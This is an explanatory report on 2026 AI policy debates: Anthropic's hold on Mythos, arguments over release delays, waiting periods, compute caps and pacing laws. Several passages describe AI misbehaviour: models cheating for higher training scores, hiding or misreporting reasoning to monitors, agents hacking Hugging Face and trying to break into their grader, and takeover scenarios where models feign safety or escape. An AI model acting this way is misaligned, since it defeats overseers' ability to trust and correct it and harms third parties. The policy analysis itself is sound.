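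Unpredictable rules can also slow a company that is not under any order. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the administration's approach as volatile. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that American developers may lose ground to Chinese labs because they cannot tell what they may release, or even use internally. Krishnan makes a similar point about legal uncertainty. Nobody has measured the effect, and METR estimates that Anthropic's progress sped up despite it.

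Alexander's hopes for policy now go well beyond a 2% cost. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) favors an agreement under which the United States and China would limit training to a slow rate, so that researchers could test each generation thoroughly. He thinks it could gain the two countries 20 to 50 years, though they might not need them all. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) also sets out a fallback in which the leading companies that take alignment seriously pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts.

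He said in 2025 that most people who want a pause want a mutual one, so none of this contradicts his claim about the race. A mutual slowdown might leave the American lead roughly where it was, although he noted that China could keep improving its chips during it. But people in both countries would wait years longer for whatever later models could do, and the 9.8 figure does not include that wait.

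## Holding back a release while development goes on: the case for and the case against

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, without slowing work on its successors. Staff began using an early version on 24 February, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the public. It gave access only to organizations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient less than three months earlier.

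Customers got a model of this class 105 days after staff did, but only part of that time was a release delay. The version staff received in February was unfinished, and the April version was much stronger, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The hold lasted 63 days, counting from 7 April, when the partners received the stronger version.

The blogger thezvi points out in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's decision to hold back a model had one precedent. OpenAI at first withheld its early model GPT-2, which turned out to be harmless. It did so as a general precaution, because it did not know what the model might do, whereas Anthropic had a specific danger in mind.

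### The head start

Mythos Preview was very good at finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws that leave software open to attack, and at writing exploits, which are code that uses those flaws to break in. Within weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

Attackers and defenders can both use this ability, but defenders need longer to benefit from it. An attacker can exploit a flaw the day they find it, while a defender has to write a patch, test it and wait for users to install it. If everyone got the model on the same day, attackers would have the advantage until patches were in place. Anthropic therefore gave defenders a head start through *Project Glasswing* (2026), which provided the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation,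 and to more than 40 other organizations. The company offered them up to $100 million in free use.

A head start lasts only until attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere. In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they expected such models to become widely available within 6 to 12 months.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a clear jump in the ability to write exploits. It combined about fifteen tests into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had launched without causing a catastrophe, was about three months ahead. The jump was also large on individual tests. In one that Cheng and colleagues describe, each model had two hours to exploit each of 898 known flaws, and Mythos Preview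 succeeded on 157, compared with 15 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

The review was less conclusive about finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organizations was 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but Project Glasswing had also paid for much extra searching. According to the startup AISLE, even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one real, low-severity vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers already used AI scanners.

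This evidence supports keeping the model from attackers, who would have gained a great deal from its skill at writing exploits. It is weaker evidence that defenders needed Mythos in particular, since they might have found many of the same flaws by spending the same money on older models. Mythos saved them work because it raised fewer false alarms and judged better which flaws were serious. Epoch AI concluded that if such abilities became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

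Patching flaws was slower than finding them. By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to an update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. But volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects, only 75 had patches. Some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly. About five months into the project, Garrity (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026) compared Anthropic's total of 26,153 findings with the company's public ledger. Fewer than a tenth had reached a maintainer. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, although Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. The total includes minor flaws and unchecked findings, so the share of serious flaws fixed was probably higher.

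The head start therefore helped companies that could fix their own code much more than it helped volunteers. Most of the known flaws in the volunteers' code were still unfixed when Fable 5 came out. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security.

Anthropic released the model without waiting for the patches because it had also been using the delay to build safeguards. On 22 May it wrote that no company had strong enough safeguards yet, and 18 days later it judged that its own were ready. Classifiers screen requests to Fable 5 and pass three kinds to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8: requests about hacking, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities. Anthropic reported that requests were passed on in fewer than 5% of sessions. Participants in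 a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, meaning a general method of getting past the safeguards, in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one. Approved defenders get the same model without the hacking safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

This arrangement preserves the defenders' advantage in hacking and ends the delay for most other uses. If the classifiers keep working, a company has much less reason to withhold a whole model from the public because of one dangerous skill.

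### Lifland's case against a release-only delay

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project tentatively believes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. He made the case in late June in *Beware delaying public deployment*. He counted four months of delay by then, starting from the first internal use and not treating the launch of Fable 5 as the end.

Lifland mainly fears that an AI system will take control of the world, either for goals that no human shares or on behalf of a small group of people. He describes the route to such a takeover as a loop:

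1. A company puts a model to work internally, and the model helps to build a more capable successor.
2. The company releases the successor. If it is able and inclined to take over, it does. Otherwise the company puts it to work internally, and the loop begins again.

Lifland thinks a safety test just before release would come too late to prevent an AI takeover, even though the takeover itself would happen after a release. If a model has the wrong goals while it runs the company's research, the successor it builds will probably have them too, and may be capable enough to pass the test despite them. He illustrates this with *AI 2027*, his group's fictional scenario. In late 2027 a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research and builds Agent-5, and by December the leaders of the company and the government defer to Agent-5. A descendant of Agent-5 kills off humanity in 2030, but the last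 good chance to prevent this came before Agent-5 existed or soon after.

The loop applies to Mythos only to the extent that Mythos could do the research. Anthropic concluded that the model could not compress two years of AI progress into one, and that AI assistance did not explain its unusually large gains over earlier models, but it was less confident in this conclusion than for any previous model. Lifland's loop therefore describes future models better than it describes Mythos, his main example.

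A company may spend much more time on precautions for a model's public launch than for its internal use, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Before staff widely used the model, Anthropic reviewed its alignment for 24 hours, which it had never done with an earlier model. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that the model's most concerning behavior emerged only later, in monitored internal use. The difference in time is partly reasonable, since a stranger is more likely than an employee to use a model for crime. But delaying public release does not stop a model from misbehaving on the company's own computers.

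### What a wide internal-public gap does

Lifland also objects that delaying a release widens the internal-public gap. People outside the company judge AI by outdated models and have less time to react to what the newest ones can do. In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see progress speed up, which is partly why nobody acts effectively. A delay also concentrates power, because only a few people can use the best systems. Outsiders lose tools that could help them prepare, such as AI that helps people form accurate beliefs and coordinate. Safety researchers elsewhere have only weaker models to study and to help with their work.

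Giving selected partners early access recovers some of these benefits, but Lifland guesses that it misses most of them. Project Glasswing supports his guess. Its partners could use Mythos only for cybersecurity, so they learned a lot about its hacking abilities but had little chance to learn how it would affect office work or scientific research.

A public model also attracts scrutiny from users, researchers, journalists and competitors. Kwon and Casper point out that a model used only internally gets none of this scrutiny, so outsiders learn only what the company decides to disclose. They contrast AI companies with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see live monitoring data.

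Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages for Mythos, a model it was not selling, and its announcement warned the public that AI had become much better at hacking. A company can therefore warn the public without releasing a model, but outsiders then find it hard to check its claims. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejected the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic refused to release details. Wider access would have let him and others test the claim themselves. Inspectors like those at nuclear plants could also check such claims without a public release, but inspection would not spread the model's benefits.

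A delay of fixed length also opens a wider gap as progress speeds up. A 60-day delay leaves the public 60 points behind if models improve by one point a day on some scale, and 120 points behind if they improve by two. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which implies that a delay in 2026 opens about twice the gap that the same delay would have in 2025.

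### Misuse, rivals and the hope of stronger rules

Lifland accepts that a release delay probably reduces misuse in the short run, when a model first becomes able to help someone cause a catastrophe. He is unsure about the next one to five years, because gradual public release lets people learn about the risks and lets many more defenders prepare. Over the longer run he thinks delay is probably harmful, because the worst dangers may come from technologies that later AI systems invent, and a society with more experience of AI should handle those better. He adds that the risk varies by field. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but a model can refuse to help with them while hindering defenders less.

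Lifland considers the risk of catastrophe from models at Mythos's level quite low. Anthropic also judged that catastrophic risks remained low, and noted that its own safety policy did not require it to hold the model back. They differ on how much weight to give harm short of a global catastrophe. Anthropic cites a rough estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. If an open release had raised that cost by 1% for the 63 days of the hold, the extra damage would have been about $860 million. Attacks on hospitals can also kill people. Nobody knows how much cybercrime would have risen, but on this point the case for a short hold seems stronger than Lifland allows.

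He also considers a more ambitious strategy, in which companies always keep the models available to the public well behind the frontier to give defenders as large an advantage as possible. This might be the best protection against misuse for some years. But it would be expensive and take great discipline, and if the public suddenly got a much stronger model, people would be less prepared than if they had seen each improvement as it came.

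Lifland thinks the biggest drawback of early release is plausibly its effect on rivals. Other companies can use a public model in their own AI research, or train their models on its outputs, a technique called distillation. Both would bring powerful AI sooner and shrink the leading company's lead. He guesses that the benefits of release outweigh this drawback. A public model should speed up research most at companies that are far behind, since a close competitor has a nearly equal model of its own.

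Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its public models for frontier AI research, and Lifland thinks that such safeguards could reduce the problem. But they are in some tension with the rest of his argument. If a company's staff can use a model to build its successor and nobody else can use it for AI research, the public still lacks access for the use that worries him most. The blocks could also hinder outside safety researchers, whose work often resembles the research that the company wants to prevent.

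Lifland gives four reasons to doubt that companies could handle a model capable of taking over just by testing it well and not releasing it if it is dangerous. The model might pretend to be safe. It might outmaneuver the people who want to keep it from the public. It would be so useful that competition between companies or countries would push its owner to release it. Or it might escape, or thieves might steal it and release it. Most of these problems would also weaken a test before internal use, but the company would then be testing an earlier and less capable model, which should find it harder to deceive anyone.

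Finally, a release delay might be a first step toward limits on internal use or on development itself. Lifland thinks this is very possible, and asks people who support release rules for this reason to admit it, at least to themselves. By the end of November, Anthropic was also restricting some internal use and slowing its own development, which fits this idea but does not prove that the hold on Mythos led to those steps. Governments have moved less in this direction, and most of the law in force still applies at release.

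Lifland advises delaying public release only if development and internal use also slow down. He calls this advice tentative, and he is far from confident that existing release rules do more harm than good.

### Releasing a model before using it for research

Lifland thinks the best policy for a model that can nearly or fully automate AI research would be to release it publicly before using it for internal research. If the model is too dangerous to release or to use internally, it may be too dangerous to train, because it could escape or persuade people to deploy it.

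This would reverse the order Anthropic followed with Mythos. If the company had kept the model out of its research until a public version was ready on 9 June, its researchers would have waited 105 days. Each day that the release was held back would then also delay the model's contribution to its successor. A waiting period also restricts research use, but it ends on a fixed date whether or not the public has the model.

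Barring a company from using its best research tool until the public had it would give the company a strong reason to hurry the launch, because each extra week of safety testing would be a week without faster research. Internal use also helps a company discover how a model behaves, as it did with Mythos. Lifland gives this point some weight, but he would rather have companies learn about a new model in settings where less is at stake than in AI research.

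The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) favors a different order. Under many of the assumptions in his working paper on when to develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), it is best to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal, and considers the interests of individual people rather than the total number who might ever live. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If Lifland is right, a pause that stops only public access is badly designed, because the model can go on building its successors.

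### Models that may never be released

By November some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were considering an indefinite release delay. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that many staff no longer believed their companies could safely release their best internal models. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, enough to show that the worry is real but not how many employees share it. The sources described models that cheat to get higher scores during trial-and-error training, and some that hide their reasoning or give a false account of it to the people monitoring them.

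One proposal is to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently. The public could still benefit from what the models produce. For instance, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. But if the companies went on training new models, the gap between their internal models and the public ones would keep growing, and the companies alone would decide which results to share.

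Holding back releases would not contain the danger either. Mills notes that unreleased models were behind the hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Lifland worries that making companies liable for the harm their models do would delay releases without affecting internal use, assuming that internal use does no direct harm. The hack weakens this argument, because an unreleased model that breaks into another company's computers does direct harm, which a well-written liability law could cover.

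An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Lifland's position is close to this. Some of the insiders Mills describes go further and want companies to stop training new models.

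## The view that development itself should be slowed

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other frontier laboratories signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece, 2026). According to the AI Futures Project, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

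The signers wanted the ability to slow down but did not yet ask any company to do so. Alarm then grew as details of the Hugging Face hack came out. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a blog post from August, recounts that OpenAI's models had access to a shared message board during months of training, and that OpenAI noticed this only after the models had broken into Hugging Face.

In September Amodei called for an actual slowdown. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were doing more of the work of building their successors. He feared that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. His other reason was the hack, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with similar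 motives and greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That forecast rests on his judgment of how fast capabilities are growing. Both reasons concern dangers that arise before a model is released.

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks alignment researchers can learn a great deal from current models. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. But the same reasoning could always favor waiting a little longer before slowing down, since next year's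 models would teach researchers even more.

He also recognizes that a slowdown could postpone cures for diseases. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. But he stresses that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" and that progress will still seem fast.

### Five principles for a law

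Amodei outlined a law for frontier companies in his November essay. Its five principles, as Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Lifland report them, are these:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks, including those from poor alignment, monitoring and security, each time it begins to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. It discloses serious incidents publicly.
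2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If a model poses an unacceptable risk to the public, the government can block its release, its training or its internal use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, and check whether its safety practices are adequate and work as described.
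4. **A speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency can lengthen the period substantially.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law moderates "the rate at which AI capabilities advance across the industry". It does so by setting capability thresholds. A company may not train or deploy a model that crosses one unless its safety and security have kept up.

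A company could comply with the first three principles without slowing down, unless the government used its power to block a model. That power would go further than existing laws because it would cover training and internal use. Amodei wants a well-defined process for such decisions so that they aren't arbitrary or secretive. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. Any limit on work inside a company also needs verification, which embedded evaluators could provide.

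Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stronger laws in most areas, and he does not want compliance to shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. But he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, and objects that its effort to stay ahead pushes other companies to race too.

Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised to regulate AI. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. For now, most of the slowing depends on voluntary action by companies. Besides postponing pretraining, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from its main capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: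 Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Amodei warns against relying on self-regulation because a single company that defects can put the public at risk.

### Waiting periods

During a waiting period, a company's capabilities researchers have to keep working with an older model. Parekh reports that in Anthropic's 14-day experiment, staff may use the new model for safety and security research from the first day.

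If a company finishes a significantly better model every 120 days and its capabilities researchers must wait 14 days before using each one, they spend about 12% of their time using the previous model. With a 60-day wait, this rises to half their time, and with a 90-day wait, to three quarters. They keep working during the wait, so it normally delays progress at the frontier by less than its full length. The size of the delay depends on how much better the new model is at research.

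In August, the AI Futures Project suggested a much longer wait, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if its training had ended perhaps nine months earlier. If a new model came every 120 days, researchers would always be two or three models behind. Lifland also wants a longer wait than Amodei proposes. His group projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the main milestones in automation by roughly two to five months. He still welcomes the 14-day experiment, partly because it lets a company practice.

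A waiting period can make research safer as well as slower. It delays any attempt by a model to sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own goals, which is the danger in Lifland's loop. It also gives staff time to study the model. Fourteen days is much longer than the 24 hours Anthropic spent on its first review of Mythos, but it might still be too short, since Mythos's most worrying behavior appeared only in later use. However, staff can use a new model for other work during the wait, and may discover such behavior before the model starts work on its successor.

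Customers may even get a model before the company's own capabilities researchers do. If those researchers must wait 60 days and the company launches the model on the tenth day, customers can use it in their own work 50 days earlier.

### Compute caps

In November, Larsen and Dean proposed a cap on capabilities research. A company would log every job on its chips, recording who ran it and for how long. It would then use AI and human reviewers to classify the jobs by whether they contribute to capabilities. Those that do include experiments with better algorithms, preparing training data, and training a stronger model. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them.

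Their illustration shows where the computing power might go:

| Use of computing power | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and training | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safety and other research that adds little to capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customers would get about 2.7 times as much computing power as before. A company with a million chips would use 510,000 of them to serve customers instead of 190,000. It could raise usage limits, lower prices or let its models work longer on each problem. People benefit only if they have a use for the extra capacity, but many customers run into usage limits or high prices.

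The cap slows development without adding any delay to the release of finished models. In the notation introduced earlier, the lag *L* between staff and public access stays the same while *F*(*t*) rises more slowly, so the internal-public gap shrinks. If progress runs at half its former speed, a model that reaches customers 60 days after staff is half as far behind the best internal model as before. However, later models reach customers later than they would have without the cap. A hospital could run today's model on many more cases, but would wait longer for a model that can do something new.

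A cap on the *share* of computing power also loosens as a company grows. Once its total has grown about 3.4 times, 19% of the new total equals 64% of the old one. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests a limit that wouldn't rise as a company grows, such as 10% of what companies spend on computing at the end of 2026.

Even a full pause could increase public access for a while. One way to enforce the temporary halt in the AI Futures Project's August plan is to make companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A milder option reserves at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving no more than 5% for anything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25%, which would discourage them from using it to get ahead, so auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety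 research.

Shifting computing power from research to serving customers also appeals to some people who want AI to spread faster. Leicht (2026) notes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested doing this with some of Meta's computing power, and that the investor David Sacks has made a similar argument.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. If the laboratory moves chips from customers to safety research, new capabilities arrive on schedule and the public gets less service in the meantime. If it moves them from capabilities research instead, new capabilities arrive later, and safety researchers have more time before each one.

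Gan's results challenge the view that safety requires slower development. In one scenario Gan modeled, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, reduces that chance to 51%. Where the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the chance by no more than one additional percentage point. But the starting probabilities are assumptions, and nobody knows how much a given amount of computing power would improve safety. The model also sets a deadline for every capability, which limits how much a slowdown could achieve in the model.

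### Capability thresholds

Amodei's fifth principle would make the length of the delay depend on safety. When a model reached a certain level of ability, its developer would have to show that safety and security had improved enough to match. The developer would lose little time if it could show this and would have to stop if it could not. A compute cap, by contrast, slows companies equally, however careful they are.

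Risk thresholds therefore reward safer methods. The AI Futures Project gives the example of an algorithm that is safer but ten times less efficient. A company that chose it would fall behind under a compute cap, but a risk threshold might allow the company to go further because the algorithm is safer.

Westover nonetheless argues against relying on thresholds now. In the version Westover criticizes, a company must halt development if it cannot convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape control. Halting may take longer than expected, so even a company that knows exactly where the danger begins should not wait until then to slow down, just as a driver heading for a cliff should not wait until the edge to brake. Thieves could also steal a company's methods before it has built any model that auditors would block. This second point is weaker against Amodei's proposal,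 which requires better security as well as safety and can block training.

Westover's most serious objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgment while companies pressed them to approve models, and would probably approve dangerous ones. They might also favor some companies over others, or block a model for too long.

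In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, separates the ability to evaluate risk from the ability to restrain development. A threshold works only if both are good. A compute cap can restrain development even when evaluation is poor, though someone still has to decide how strict to make it.

Lifland currently prefers compute caps, but his group's August plan describes a maximum level of risk, enforced by outside assessors, as its best guess at the *ideal* system. The plan gives the example of allowing each company less than a 1% existential risk per month, meaning the risk of a disaster that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. A company that stayed just under this limit every month would run a risk of about 11% over a year. Assessors cannot yet measure this risk well, let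 alone the small differences that the system would require them to measure, so Lifland and Westover have the better case for now. Their case would weaken if the science of risk assessment matured.

### How much slowing is enough

Amodei rejects a pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, because its benefits are so great, and because he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. A pause would allow time to negotiate and show China that the United States was serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without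 losing.

Coordination with China was the third step in Amodei's September plan, so he and Lifland are closer on diplomacy than they may appear. They differ mainly on how long alignment research needs. If an extra year or two is enough, rules within one country might provide it, but if the research takes a decade, the rules in Amodei's outline would slow companies down and still leave them without a solution. Neither can show how long the research will take, but Lifland's plan depends less on it going well.

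Leicht uses "pacing" to mean choosing how fast development proceeds, and speeding up again when institutions can cope. He compares it to flattening the curve of an epidemic. He argues that pacing is separate from safety law, because a person could want strict safety standards without wanting slower progress, or oppose such standards and still want society to have more time. Passing a bill can take longer than a generation of models lasts, and much can go wrong between quarterly reports.

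Leicht complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, so opponents attack ideas that supporters do not hold, and supporters promise benefits that might never appear. He distinguishes three approaches: limits on inputs such as computing power, safety standards that a company must meet before it continues, and speed limits that allow only so much progress at a time. He would combine them in sequence. Amodei also calls his waiting period a speed limit, but it restricts a research tool and sets no maximum on progress.

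Leicht considers most methods almost unworkable today, but the AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require pacing now with essentially no preparation, although preparing would make it cheaper and more effective. Both could be right, since a crude halt takes much less preparation than a system that adjusts the speed of progress. Leicht fears that politicians without a better plan will resort to crude measures such as shutting down a laboratory or banning the deployment of new models. A ban on public deployment alone would let the companies continue the research it was meant to slow.

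### Would progress come back in a jump?

Critics of slowing down often argue that it would create an "overhang". Chips and ideas would keep accumulating while a rule limited training, and companies could use them all at once when the rule ended. Capabilities might then jump when the world is least ready.

According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, such a jump happens only if the rule ends suddenly, or stops working, and companies can catch up with where they would have been. Suppose a pause lasts *p* months and companies immediately recover a fraction *k* of the lost progress when it ends. The jump is worth *kp* months of ordinary progress, and the lasting delay is (1 − *k*)*p* months. After a 12-month pause with *k* at one quarter, companies would make three months' progress at once and remain nine months behind their old schedule. If *k* were 1, there would be no lasting delay.

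The true value is probably somewhere in between, and nobody has a good historical case for estimating it. There are reasons to think it is well below 1. Companies learn from each training run how to do a larger one. New models also speed up research, bring in revenue and attract investors and skilled staff, so a company that has gone without new models has fewer resources when it resumes development.

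Even a moderate jump in capabilities after a limit on training is lifted could do harm, because safety researchers learn most from models close to the dangerous level and would have less time to study them. AI Impacts suggests planning from the start for what follows the limit, for example by raising it gradually. A stable rule that companies cannot evade produces no jump.

The danger also depends on the policy. Repealing a 60-day waiting period would give researchers the newest model at most 60 days sooner. When a compute cap ends, however, a company can quickly move a large share of its chips back to research. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, capabilities research would get 3.4 times as much computing power, and customers would lose most of what they had gained. Raising the cap in small steps would protect both customers and safety researchers from a sudden change.

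Leicht has argued that now is a good time to continue development, partly because of the small overhang, the number of competing developers, and the democracies' control of the supply chain. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* objects that he treats a pause as if it meant picking a future at random from all the possible ones. Most of today's conditions would probably survive a short pause, though fewer might survive a long one.

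Some people fear the opposite, that progress would never recover. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI depends on the momentum of investment, and that a pause would probably scare investors away and cause an "AI winter", a long period of little funding or progress. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this as strange as a person on fire refusing water for fear of never getting warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will have strong reasons to return to it. Wolajacy's worry also applies less to a compute cap than to a complete halt, because companies could keep earning money from a growing number of customers while research slowed.

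## Does a later release slow capability progress?

Delaying the release of a finished model slows capability progress only if it hinders the research that produces the next one. Larsen and Dean point out that a policy slows AI development either by cutting an input, such as computing power or human or automated labor, or by making a company use its inputs less efficiently. Public access to a model is not itself a research input, but delaying release can change how much money, computing power, data and staff time a company has for research, and not all of these changes slow the research.

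### How a late launch could affect research

A natural starting assumption is that delaying a model's release does not slow capability progress at all, because the developer's researchers can keep using the model during the delay, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, counts a delay in *internal* deployment as a restriction on research inputs, because it deprives researchers of an assistant. Delaying only public access does not directly restrict their work.

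A hold might speed up research. If customers use the company's models less because the newest one isn't on sale, the company can run experiments on the spare chips. A formula in Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, allows a rough estimate of the effect. It treats software progress, meaning better methods that get more ability out of the same computing power, as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, 64% of a company's computing power goes to capabilities research and 19% to customers. If a hold cut customer use by a tenth and researchers got all the freed chips, they would have 3% more computing power, and software would improve about 1.3% faster. The company would gain less than half a day of progress over a 30-day hold. The actual gain would probably be smaller, since most customers would go on using the older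 model.

Lost revenue, by contrast, would slow progress, and this effect is probably larger. A later launch postpones income that pays for chips, and it also postpones evidence of what the new model can earn. Epoch AI expects investors to increase spending on computing power in steps, checking the returns from deployed products before they commit more.

Suppose a company sells 10% less whenever it has to rely on its older model, and a rule delays every launch by 30 days in a 120-day cycle. The company loses 2.5% of its sales. If it therefore buys 2.5% less computing power, while its supply grows by 180% a year, it reaches each level of computing power about nine days later. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) assumes this growth rate for a model of AI progress. If capability depended only on computing power, the pass-through would be about 0.3. The delay would stay at nine days over successive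 launches as long as the loss stayed at 2.5%. It would double if research made up half of the company's computing budget and took the whole cut.

A company can avoid much of the slowdown from delayed revenue by borrowing, raising money from investors or cutting other spending. It also orders chips long before it uses them, so delaying a launch hardly affects how many chips it has at the time. One company's delay also has little effect on the price of computing. For decades, chips became cheaper largely because of demand from other buyers, such as people who play video games, although AI companies now account for more of the market.

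A company also learns less from users while a model is on hold. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, customer use that feeds back into training accounts for only 2% of computing power, and the older model keeps producing such data. But data from real use may matter more in the future. Ronbodkin quotes Tom Reed's argument that outside coding, most of the data needed for superintelligence "will only become available through deployment of AI models throughout the economy." If Reed is right, a 30-day delay could set back some kinds of progress by close to 30 days. This is the best argument for a high pass-through, but it applies mainly to work such as management, where it may take months to learn whether a model's advice was good. A computer can check much of a model's coding and mathematics without customers.

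Rivals cannot build on a model that nobody outside the company can use. The AI Futures Project observes that slower American development would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to steal or distill from. A release delay prevents only distillation, since thieves can steal a model before its launch. The delay mainly slows companies that are behind, so it has little effect on progress at the capability frontier unless one of them was about to overtake the leader.

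Testing slows research if it takes up researchers' time. By Tadepalli's formula, researchers who spend 2% of their time on launch tests slow software progress by about 1.1%, a delay of eight hours over 30 days. There is no such delay if a separate team runs the tests. The newspaper Beijing Business Today (北京商报) reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to its security and reliability teams in 2026. The move may have slowed Anthropic's products more than its research.

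Monitoring models during development takes more compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the amount at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (inference means running a model without updating it). If half of a company's research computing were monitored inference, this would slow software progress by about 4%, or more than a day a month. But a company that monitors its research uses this extra compute whether or not it delays a release.

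These examples use assumed inputs, so they give only a sense of scale. Apart from lost revenue and perhaps lost user data, the effects on the leading company amount to hours for each 30-day delay. A pass-through between zero and about 0.3 therefore seems reasonable for a rule that delays only public access. It would be higher if progress came to depend heavily on data from real use.

### Modeled delays

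Lifland, Larsen, Dean and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project have estimated how far several measures would set back AI development. They give no figure for the effect of delaying public release alone, and no other forecaster appears to have published one.

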